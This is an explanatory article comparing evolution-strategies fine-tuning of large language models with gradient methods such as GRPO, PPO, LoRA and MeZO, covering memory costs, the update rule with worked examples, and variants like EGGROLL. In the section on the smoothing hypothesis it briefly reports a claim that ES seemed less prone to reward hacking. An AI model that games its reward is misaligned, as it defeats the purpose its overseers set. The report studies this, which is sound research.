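# Evolutionary updates to large language models compared with gradient fine-tuning: search cost and preserved behaviour

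## Fine-tuning a language model with and without gradients

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a task or a style of answering. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the network uses to multiply and combine its inputs. Training changes these numbers. Developers nearly always train with gradients, which show how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower some measure of performance. Evolution strategies (ES) need no gradients. They make many copies of the model, add different random noise to the weights of each copy, and score the copies. They then move the original weights by an average of the noise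 that gives more weight to high-scoring copies. Since 2025 researchers have used ES on models with billions of weights, and they disagree about how much computation it takes and how it affects abilities that the score does not measure.

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. Many experiments start from an "Instruct" model, which its developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions after pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) treats fine-tuning and prompting as the two common ways to adapt a model. Prompting changes only the model's input, so it can't damage what the weights already encode, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and can.

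### Backpropagation and its memory

When a model reads a prompt and produces probabilities, it makes a forward pass, in which each layer of the network takes the numbers from the layer below and passes its own results up. In training, a formula compares the output with a target and gives a single number, the loss. Backpropagation then works from the top layer down, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. For example, if a network has a single weight of 3 and the input is 2, the output is 6. If the target is 10, the squared error is 16. The derivative of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.16. Backpropagation calculates this derivative for each of several billion weights in one backward pass, and an optimizer, most often Adam, uses the derivatives to adjust the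 weights slightly.

Fine-tuning with gradients requires memory for the weights, a gradient for each weight, the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight, and the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, count 2 bytes per weight for the model, 2 for the gradients, 8 for Adam's averages and 4 for a more precise master copy of the weights. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, before any activations. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, leave out the master copy and get a minimum of 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. Running the 8-billion-weight model without training it takes 2 bytes per weight, about 16 GB, plus some working space.

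Activation memory is harder to estimate because it grows with the length and number of texts in a batch. For a model of one billion weights, *A Memory Efficient Randomized Subspace Optimization Method for Training Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the optimizer takes up a substantial share of memory at small batch sizes, while activations take up nearly all of it at large ones. Engineers can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward sweep, which Yang and Wen estimate takes 30% more computation and saves over 80% of activation memory. They can also move most of the data off the graphics processor (GPU) into the host computer's cheaper memory. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion weights this way, using a single GPU and 1.5 TB of host memory. A method without backpropagation therefore does save memory, but how much depends on the gradient set-up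 it is compared with.

Another way to save memory is to train fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes the original weights and trains only a compact correction to them. A layer's weights form a matrix, or rectangular table, and the correction added to it is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, whereas two matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 hold 8,000. The 4 is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the correction can take. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

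Studies disagree on whether LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried, while Yang and Wen cite later work in which it fell short in many cases. Comparing ES on all the weights with gradient training using LoRA changes both the training method and the parameters being trained.

### Learning from example answers and learning from a score

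Gradient fine-tuning comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and desired responses, and training raises the probability of each response token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. An update on the answer "Canberra" raises its probability above 0.3, and some others must fall because the probabilities add up to one.

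In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from examples. A scorer, such as a program that checks arithmetic or a second model trained on human preferences, rates the answers, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can return only "right" or "wrong", because training differentiates the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, not the score. Computing that gradient still requires backpropagation.

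The two best-known algorithms of this kind differ in what they compare a score with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually trains a separate value model to predict the score, and credits an answer with the actual score minus the prediction, called the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also describes a rule that limits each update by removing the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one beyond a set range. With a range of 20%, a token that helped and had a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once its probability reaches 0.12.

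The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO keeps the limit on each update but drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the scores of the group. Suppose it samples four answers to "What is 17 × 6?" and the one right answer scores 1 while the others score 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes the entire right answer more likely, including any clumsy steps, and each entire wrong answer less likely.

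If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the update. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the group's size and how much the scores vary, so GRPO runs often use many answers per prompt. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 per prompt and raised a 7-billion-weight model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. Most direct comparisons with ES use GRPO as the gradient method.

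Without a constraint, reinforcement learning can move a model far from its earlier way of writing. *DeepSeekMath* therefore includes a penalty for distance from a reference model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" or "no" with a probability of 0.5 each, and a fine-tuned model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, weighted by the new probabilities: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the probabilities had not changed. The direction also matters, since swapping the two models gives about 0.51. KL divergence compares only outputs, so it can be close to 0 on the tested texts even when the two models have quite different weights.

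Accuracy on a single answer also doesn't measure the range of answers a model can still produce. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that the model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one example problem, a single sample succeeded with a probability of 0.17. Ten independent samples all fail with a probability of 0.83¹⁰, or 0.16, so pass@10 is about 84%. Another problem had a success rate of 0.005, which still gives a pass@100 of roughly 39%. Because using a measured success rate in this formula biases the result, Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per problem and computed the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain a correct one. Fine-tuning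 can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100 if the model starts repeating its most common solution and stops producing rare ones.

### Evolution applied to the weights

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an evolutionary update as a cycle, using terms from biology. The algorithm perturbs ("mutates") a set of weights to produce a population of variants, then runs each variant on the task and records a score ("fitness"). It then selects the best variants or recombines them to form the starting point for the next generation. In ES, the recombination is an average of the perturbations, weighted by score. The cycle needs only forward passes, so there is no need to store gradients, Adam's averages or the activations used for backpropagation.

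GRPO samples several answers from one set of weights, whereas ES adds random noise to the weights to make several copies of the model, each of which can give its single most probable answer. If four copies scored as in the example above, with one right and three wrong, an ES step could standardize their scores to the same +1.73 and −0.58. It would then multiply the noise in each copy's weights by that copy's standardized score, without using the individual tokens of the answers. In practice, each copy answers a batch of prompts and receives one score for the whole batch.

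This makes it easy to use scores that depend on several answers together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used ES to train a model's answers to agree with its separate statements about whether it knows the answer, arguing that training on individual examples cannot directly optimize the relation between the two outputs. This is a fair objection to supervised fine-tuning, but a weaker one to reinforcement learning, which can also use a score for a pair of outputs.

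Evolutionary methods differ in how they vary the weights and how they use the scores. Noise averaging, which recent work on language models calls ES, keeps one central set of weights and draws noise of a fixed size around it. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) also learns which weights should vary together, using a table with an entry for each pair of weights. A billion weights would require about 10¹⁸ entries, so CMA-ES has remained limited to small problems. Genetic algorithms maintain separate individuals, keep the fittest and mutate or cross them, without averaging noise across the population. Evolved merging starts from several existing models and searches for a good way to combine their weights.

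All of these produce a model with new weights, unlike much other work on evolution and language models. Some researchers evolve the wording of prompts, and others have a language model propose changes to a computer program and keep the programs that score best. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so the question of how the search affected its other abilities does not arise.

### From the 1970s to 2025

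Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies (ES) in Germany, in work published in 1973 and 1977, to optimize technical systems and numerical models. Researchers later used ES to optimize the weights of small neural networks. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used ES to train deep networks that played Atari video games and controlled simulated robots. ES did better than A3C, an established reinforcement learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. It needed between three and ten times as much data to match A3C on most games, but skipping backpropagation and the value model cut the computation by about a factor of three. The main strength of ES was that training ran much faster when spread across many machines. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core computer and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

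These networks were small by present standards. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) write in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that earlier ES applications typically involved no more than a few million weights, often with populations of 10,000 or more. There were theoretical reasons to expect that ES would struggle with larger networks. Random noise tests one direction at a time in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights, and Salimans and colleagues cited an analysis in which, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the dimension. They replied that what matters is the difficulty of the problem, not the number of weights, and they had obtained slightly better results with larger networks. In a later analysis by Vemula and colleagues (2019), the cost of exploring in weight space rose with the square of the number of weights. Most researchers expected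 evolution to scale poorly, and those who tried it on language models usually reduced the number of weights first. One group evolved only the last layer of a model, 325 weights in all, and another evolved an adapter with at most 1,600. A genetic algorithm applied to 9.5 million weights did worse than Adam.

In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues applied ES without any such reduction, using a population of 30 to tune all the weights of seven models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They reported higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. Their paper, *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, appeared as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

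Qiu and colleagues call this the first successful use of ES for full fine-tuning at the scale of billions of weights. That claim depends somewhat on what counts as ES. Malladi and colleagues had already published MeZO in 2023, which fine-tunes language models by perturbing their weights and measuring the effect. The usual term for that approach is "zero-order gradient estimation", which Salimans and colleagues list as another name for their own kind of ES. The 2025 work was new mainly in its reported performance against reinforcement learning with so few noisy copies per step.

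That result leaves two questions open. The first is how many answers the model must generate to reach a given score, and how much arithmetic, memory, time and preliminary tuning this takes compared with gradient fine-tuning. The second is how much of the model's other behaviour the search preserves, since it adds noise to every weight and the score covers only one task. Most of the direct evidence on both questions compares ES with reinforcement learning, chiefly GRPO, so the findings may not apply to comparisons with supervised fine-tuning.

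## The evolution strategies update, step by step

The algorithm that Qiu and colleagues applied to models of up to 14 billion weights is short enough to work through by hand on a model with two weights. They simplified the 2017 algorithm by leaving out several refinements, including the Adam optimizer and the practice of testing each noise vector together with its negative, to see how well the core method works without them.

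### One step of the algorithm

Let θ be the current weights, written as one long list of numbers. The algorithm draws N noise vectors, each a list of random numbers as long as θ. Each number comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algorithm then multiplies the nth vector, εₙ, by σ and adds the result to the weights to get the nth noisy copy of the model, θ + σεₙ.

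Most of the published comparisons use Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues set N to 30 and σ to 0.001 for this puzzle, so about two thirds of the weights in each copy differed from the originals by less than 0.001.

Each copy answers a batch of prompts, and a program scores the answers. In an experiment on small Sudoku puzzles, the batch was the entire training set of 800 puzzles. The scoring rule can be simple. To train a model to give short answers, Qiu and colleagues used the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. If the prompt is "Solve: 3+5=" and the model replies "The answer is 8.", the reply has 16 characters and the shortest correct answer, "8", has one, so the reply scores −15.

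The copies use greedy decoding, so they always output the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Each copy therefore gives the same answer to a prompt every time, and any difference between two copies' scores on the same prompts comes from their weights.

The algorithm then turns the N scores into z-scores, standardizing them as GRPO does within a group of answers, so a copy that scores one standard deviation above the mean gets +1. The new weights are

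θ + α × (1/N) × Σ zₙεₙ

where zₙ is the nth copy's z-score and Σ adds up the products for all N copies. Copies with above-average scores pull the weights in the direction of their noise, and copies with below-average scores push them the opposite way. The algorithm then discards the noise and draws a new set around the new weights.

A single copy can dominate this sum. If one copy out of 30 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the z-scores are +5.39 and −0.19. The update then multiplies the successful copy's noise by 0.18α and each other copy's noise by −0.006α.

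### Two weights and four copies

Suppose that a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0, and that its score is −(w₁ − 1)². The score is highest when w₁ is 1, and w₂ has no effect on it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each noise value be +1 or −1 instead of Gaussian, let σ be 0.1, and suppose that the four draws cover all the combinations:

| Noise | Weights of the copy | Score | z-score | z-score × noise |
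|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.81 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| (+1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.81 | +1 | (+1, −1) |
| (−1, +1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −1.21 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −1.21 | −1 | (+1, +1) |

The average of the last column is (1, 0), so the algorithm has found the right direction without calculating a derivative. With a step size of 0.05, the weights move to (0.05, 0) and the score rises from −1 to about −0.90.

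Random draws are rarely this well balanced. Suppose they are (+1, +1), (+1, +1), (−1, −1) and (−1, +1). The scores and z-scores are the same as before, but the average is now (1, 0.5). Although w₂ has no effect on the score, it moves to 0.025 because its noise happened to have the same sign as the z-score in three of the four copies.

A larger population makes these chance movements smaller but doesn't remove them. A weight's typical chance movement is α divided by the square root of N, which is 0.5α with four copies and 0.18α with 30. At the Countdown settings, this is about 0.00009 per step, roughly a tenth of the noise in each copy. In a model with billions of weights, nearly every weight moves like this at every step, and the movements add up over hundreds of steps.

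### Seeds, layers and machines

Each noise vector is as large as the model, so storing 30 of them would take as much memory as 30 extra models. Qiu and colleagues instead store only the 30 random seeds used to generate the noise. A seed is the starting value for a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence, so the program can regenerate each noise vector when it needs it.

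The program also changes the model in place, one layer at a time. It sets the generator to a copy's seed, then draws noise for each layer and adds σ times that noise to the layer's weights. After scoring the copy, it resets the generator to the same seed and subtracts the same noise, which restores the original weights apart from rounding errors. For the final update, the program regenerates the noise for each seed and layer, multiplies it by αzₙ/N and adds it to the weights. Each process needs only enough memory to run the model and hold one layer's noise at a time.

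Qiu and colleagues' implementation differs from the formula by resetting the random number generator at every layer instead of once per copy, so each layer's noise begins with the same sequence of random numbers. Weights that share their noise in every copy receive the same update, so the search can change the weights in fewer independent ways than the formula suggests. Preliminary experiments with fully independent noise didn't give significantly different results.

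Seeds also reduce communication between machines, which is why Salimans and colleagues used them in 2017. Each machine has its own copy of the model and the seeds of all the others. It scores its own noisy copy, sends out that one number, and receives the other scores. It can then regenerate all the noise and calculate the same update as every other machine. With a population of 30, the machines exchange 30 scores per step, whereas gradient training across machines exchanges a gradient for every weight. Salimans and colleagues found that, even with 1,440 workers, reconstructing the noise and updating the weights took only a small fraction of the time, though their networks were far smaller than language models. Communication stays this low only if every machine calculates the update itself. In Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode, a single main process updates the weights and the others then copy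 them, which would mean sending the whole model between machines.

### The gradient of a blurred score

The update is precisely related to a gradient, although the algorithm never calculates one by backpropagation. Let F(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ. The possible noisy copies of that model form a cloud of points around θ, densest near the middle, with a width set by σ. Let J(θ) be the average score over this cloud. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a Gaussian-blurred version of F.

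The gradient of J takes three lines to derive:

1. J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx, where x is the weights of a copy and p(x) is the density of the cloud at x, which is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²).
2. Moving θ moves the cloud but leaves the score at any fixed point x unchanged, so only p depends on θ. The gradient of p(x) with respect to θ is p(x)(x − θ)/σ².
3. Since x − θ = σε, the gradient of J is the average of F(θ + σε) × ε, divided by σ.

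The update never differentiates F, so F can be discontinuous or have no usable slope anywhere. Averaging each copy's score times its noise over N random copies estimates σ times the gradient of J, the average score over the cloud. Without z-scoring, the expected update is therefore ασ times this gradient. Individual updates vary around this value because N is finite.

The balanced draws in the two-weight example confirm this. Multiplying the raw scores by the noise and averaging gives (0.2, 0). Dividing by σ gives (2, 0), and 2 is the slope of the score at w₁ = 0. Salimans and colleagues include this division by σ in their update, whereas Qiu and colleagues absorb it into the step size. The α of 0.0005 that Qiu and colleagues use therefore corresponds to 0.0000005 in the Salimans formula, so the step sizes in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

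Z-scoring changes the update in two ways. First, subtracting the mean removes a lot of random movement and hardly affects the expected direction. In the unbalanced draws, the raw scores would give w₂ an average of −0.405, about twice the size of the useful signal of 0.2 for w₁. All four scores are close to −1 and the noise in w₂ doesn't cancel out, so the update mostly multiplies the leftover noise by −1. After subtracting the mean, the average for w₂ is 0.1.

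Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update independent of the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 changes nothing. It also means that the length of the step no longer follows the steepness of the slope. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) showed mathematically in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that, for a score that changes linearly with the weights, the expected z-scored step is ασ times the gradient, divided by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. The random part of the step has a variance of α²/N for each weight, however strong the signal is. If the true score is flat and the copies' scores differ only through scoring errors, the algorithm still takes steps of the usual length, but in random directions.

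In the two-weight example, the slope falls by a factor of 20, from 2 at the start to 0.1 when w₁ reaches 0.95. With Gaussian noise, Hoy and colleagues' formula for a curved score gives an expected step of about 1.0α at the start and 0.58α at 0.95, so the step shrinks by less than half. These formulas are approximations because they use the long-run mean and standard deviation of the scores, while the algorithm uses the mean and standard deviation for the 30 copies it has drawn.

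### How ES differs from finite differences

A finite difference estimates a slope by changing an input slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. Doing this separately for each weight of a language model would take billions of evaluations per step. An older technique, simultaneous perturbation, changes all the weights at once in a random direction, and its code looks much like that of ES. Salimans and colleagues describe ES as a randomized form of finite differences, especially when σ is small.

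Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that describing ES as a finite-difference method misses what it optimizes. ES raises the average score of a fixed-width cloud of weight settings, which favours regions where the score stays high when the weights change. Finite differences estimate the slope at one point, so they need tiny perturbations. A companion paper, *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), makes the same distinction between optimizing a point and optimizing a population.

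The distinction has no effect in the two-weight example, because blurring the parabola lowers the score by σ² everywhere and leaves the peak where it was. Lehman and colleagues built two-dimensional landscapes in which it does matter. One has a ring of high scores around a hole where the score is zero. With σ at 0.16, ES settled with the centre of its cloud in the hole, because most of the copies then landed on the ring. With σ at 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as finite differences did. This matters for language models because the finished model is the centre of the cloud, and ES scores only the noisy copies around it.

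In another landscape, a path to higher scores gradually narrows. Finite differences followed it to the end, while ES with σ at 0.12 got stuck where too many of its copies fell off the sides. When a strip of zero score separated the starting point from a better region, ES with σ at 0.18 crossed it because its copies were spread widely enough for some to land on the far side. Finite differences could cross only with momentum, which keeps the search moving in its earlier direction. When Lehman and colleagues removed the better region, finite differences with momentum still ran into the zero-score area, while ES stayed where it was.

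Lehman and colleagues also tested a larger problem, in which a network of about 167,000 weights controlled a simulated humanoid. They trained ten networks with each of three methods: ES, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, which is a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. Once all the networks walked about equally well, they added noise to each network's weights 1,000 times. The ES networks kept a significantly larger share of their performance than the others. The noise was the same size as in ES training, so the result confirms that ES optimizes average performance over its cloud of perturbed weights. They left open whether such networks also cope better with other disturbances.

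*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the gap between the two estimates shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. The gap is the score at the centre multiplied by the average of the noise, and that average tends to zero in a large sample. This result is compatible with Lehman and colleagues', although it appears to contradict it, because the finite differences in the proof use perturbations of the same size as those in ES, whereas Lehman and colleagues' are tiny. The width of the cloud is therefore what matters in practice.

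It isn't obvious whether a σ of 0.001 makes a wide cloud for a language model. This σ is a twentieth of the value in the humanoid experiment, but the distance from the centre to a typical copy is σ times the square root of the number of weights. That distance is about 8 for the humanoid network and about 89 for a model with 8 billion weights. These distances don't measure how quickly the score changes along the way, so the humanoid result may not apply to language models.

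### Noise in the weights and noise at each token

GRPO also learns from random variation, but it varies the tokens rather than the weights. It draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so a 1,000-token answer involves 1,000 random choices. With greedy decoding, an ES copy involves one random draw, which changes the weights before the first token, and the changed weights then determine the whole answer. Salimans and colleagues describe both methods as "guess and check", on actions in reinforcement learning and on parameters in ES.

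GRPO uses the gradient of an answer's log probability, which is a sum with one term for each token. Salimans and colleagues showed that, if these terms are uncorrelated, the variance of a simple gradient estimate of this kind grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Going from 30 tokens to 3,000 would therefore multiply the variance by about 100. The corresponding term in ES depends only on the noise in the weights, so its variance doesn't grow with the length of the answer. This comparison applies when no single token has much influence on the score and both methods explore to a similar extent.

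It also concerns only length, and ES has to work despite noise in every weight. In Vemula and colleagues' analysis, the amount of search needed grows with the fourth power of the task's length when exploring through actions, and with the square of the number of weights when exploring in weight space. So which method needs less search in that analysis depends on the model and the task.

Neither ES nor GRPO identifies which tokens made an answer good. GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage, but backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the probability of each token. ES has only one score for a copy's whole batch of answers, and estimates the effect of the weights from differences between copies. PPO can use its value model to give different tokens different credit, and supervised fine-tuning provides a target for every token. ES is much less useful when such targets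 exist and backpropagation can calculate the exact gradient. In preliminary tests on recognizing handwritten digits, Salimans and colleagues found ES up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

Weight noise can also fail to produce useful variation. Salimans and colleagues found that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a network with random weights was very unlikely to reach the first key, while random actions occasionally reached it. ES on a language model has the same problem when every noisy copy fails every prompt, because the scores then contain no information about which noise helped. GRPO also gets no signal when all its sampled answers are wrong, but it randomizes tokens rather than weights, so the two methods may fail on different prompts.

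### The smoothing hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES works well on language models because averaging the score over noisy weights smooths a jagged function. In many tasks, the score depends only on the final result, and a small change in the weights can alter one early token and make a correct result wrong. With greedy decoding, the score stays constant until some token changes, and then it jumps.

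An example with a single weight shows how averaging helps. Suppose the model answers correctly only if this weight is above 0. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and its slope is zero everywhere else. If the weight is at −0.001 and σ is 0.001, about 16% of the noisy copies land above 0, or roughly five out of 30, and the update can move the weight toward them. If the weight is at −0.003, only about one copy in 740 lands above 0, and a population of 30 will nearly always contain none. Averaging therefore helps only when the jump is roughly within the range of the noise.

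Reinforcement learning also smooths the score, by averaging over sampled answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't guarantee a smooth score in weight space, and that the gradient estimates become noisier as answers get longer and as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Averaging does remove the jumps, because token probabilities change continuously with the weights. Their argument must therefore be that the averaged score is still too steep and uneven to optimize with noisy gradient estimates. They also use the hypothesis to explain why ES seemed less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose.

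Some of their results fit the hypothesis. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers, the final scores of four ES runs had a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. A smoother score could explain the more consistent runs, but so could drawing the noise once per copy instead of once per token.

If the hypothesis is right, ES should also have a greater advantage on larger models, whose scores Qiu and colleagues expect to be more jagged. Their Countdown results support this only loosely. Compared with the best of five PPO and GRPO set-ups, ES was ahead by 1.9, 3.8 and 9.9 percentage points on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and by 0.9, 6.3, 16.7 and 9.3 points on Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The lead grew with size among the Llama models but peaked at 3 billion weights among the Qwen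 models. The smallest models also solved so few puzzles with any method that the gap could hardly have been large. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is still missing. That would require measuring how the score changes between nearby sets of weights, and whether the advantage of ES depends on σ as smoothing implies.

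## Variants of the method and combinations with gradient training

Researchers have changed nearly every part of the ES step, including how many copies of the model it scores, what form the noise takes and which parameters receive it. Most of these changes save computation or memory, but each restricts or distorts the search. Several variants also use gradients for part of the training.

### MeZO and a single random direction

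*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes MeZO as a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer. A zeroth-order optimizer uses only the values of the loss, not its derivatives.

At each step, MeZO draws one noise vector, adds a small multiple of it to the weights, and measures the loss on a batch of examples. It then measures the loss again with the same multiple subtracted from the original weights. Dividing the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two points gives the slope along the vector's direction, and MeZO moves the weights downhill along it. It changes the weights in place, so it needs no more memory than running the model.

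The two-weight example shows the weakness of using a single direction. Suppose the direction is (+1, −1) and the multiple is 0.1. The scores at the two points are −0.81 and −1.21, which gives the correct slope of 0.4/0.2, or 2. But MeZO then moves both weights by the same amount, although only w₁ affects the score. Over many steps, the changes to w₁ add up while those to w₂ tend to cancel out. ES with a population of 30 does much of this averaging before it moves the weights.

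Each MeZO step therefore uses few resources, but training takes many steps. *FZOO* (2025), a later paper on the same family of methods, reports that they usually need tens of times more steps than gradient training. Malladi and colleagues nevertheless reported results comparable to backpropagation on multiple tasks, while using up to 12 times less memory and cutting GPU-hours by up to half. Most of this work used supervised losses, so the comparison is with supervised gradient fine-tuning, not GRPO. They also trained directly on accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), which have no usable gradients.

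Other researchers rate MeZO less highly. Qiu and colleagues write that it performed no better in fine-tuning than other baselines. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), summarizing the evidence in *ESSA*, write that zeroth-order optimizers match gradient methods on simple tasks but fall short in complex reasoning.

Later zeroth-order work mostly tried to reduce the noise in each step. Some of that noise arises because a loss measured on a small batch depends on which examples are in it. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, used variance reduction, which corrects for this with occasional estimates from a much larger batch. Their method raised test accuracy by up to 20% over MeZO and often passed MeZO's best accuracy in half the GPU-hours.

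FZOO tests several directions per step and adapts the step size to the standard deviation of the resulting losses. It needed a third of MeZO's forward passes and was 3% more accurate on average. On RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards, it needed 18 times fewer passes than MeZO and converged about as fast as Adam. FZOO's update is close to the z-scored ES update because both average over several directions and scale by the standard deviation.

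### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

Plain ES uses GPUs inefficiently when every copy has its own noise and answers only a few prompts. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. It reaches that speed only if it applies each weight to many inputs after loading it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, calculate that ES with different noise for every input performs less than one operation per byte, however many copies there are. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, each noisy version would have to process at least 324 inputs to use the GPU fully. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each of a few copies a large batch of prompts.

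EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues propose, changes the form of the noise. For each weight matrix, it draws two thin random matrices, A and B, and uses their product divided by the square root of the rank r. LoRA uses the same factorization for a trained correction. With r = 1, the noise for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix comes from 2,000 random numbers instead of a million.

EGGROLL saves time by splitting the calculation. Multiplying an input by the noisy matrix gives the same result as multiplying it by the original matrix and adding a small correction. With r = 1, the correction is A multiplied by the dot product of the input and B. All the copies can share the large multiplication because they use the same original matrix. At the matrix size above, EGGROLL needs 352 inputs to keep the processor busy, compared with 324 for ordinary use of the model, even when every input has different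 noise.

Sarkar and colleagues measured speeds of up to 91% of ordinary batched inference, and more than a hundred times that of plain ES at large population sizes. The speedup should be much smaller over a setup like Qiu and colleagues', in which each copy of the model already answers hundreds of prompts.

An ES update can have high rank even when the noise added to each copy has low rank. In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row, but the sum of two such matrices usually has rank 2. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, as does one with its 1 in the bottom right, but their sum is the identity matrix, which has rank 2. The ES update is a weighted sum of the noise from all N copies, so if each copy's noise has rank r, the update to a matrix with m rows and n columns has a rank equal to the smallest of N × r, m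 and n. With r = 1, the update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has rank 30 for a population of 30, and full rank for a population of 1,000. Later steps draw new noise, so the accumulated change can reach a higher rank than any single update, whereas the rank of LoRA's total correction never exceeds the limit chosen at the start.

In exchange, EGGROLL gives up independent noise. A million entries built from 2,000 random numbers depend on one another, and extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The update formula still treats the entries as independent and Gaussian. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/r if scores are bounded, and that even rank-1 noise gives the correct update in the limit of very many weights if σ shrinks fast enough as the model grows. This limit does not give the size of the error in a particular model, so the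 experiments matter more. On 16 control tasks, EGGROLL did about as well as ordinary ES on seven, better on seven and worse on two.

For language models, Sarkar and colleagues mainly used RWKV-7, a recurrent model. A transformer, the usual design, stores data for every earlier token as it generates an answer. RWKV-7 uses a fixed amount of memory instead, which leaves room to run more copies at once. With one GPU and equal time, a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO only 64, so the architecture probably accounts for part of the difference.

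The results on a transformer were closer. Training on mathematics problems with EGGROLL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on five benchmarks from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average that reinforcement learning reached. EGGROLL scored 8.4 points higher than reinforcement learning on MATH500 and 8.8 points lower on MinervaMath. The reinforcement learning figures come from a different paper. Sarkar and colleagues matched its main settings, but this is still a weaker test than running both methods side by side.

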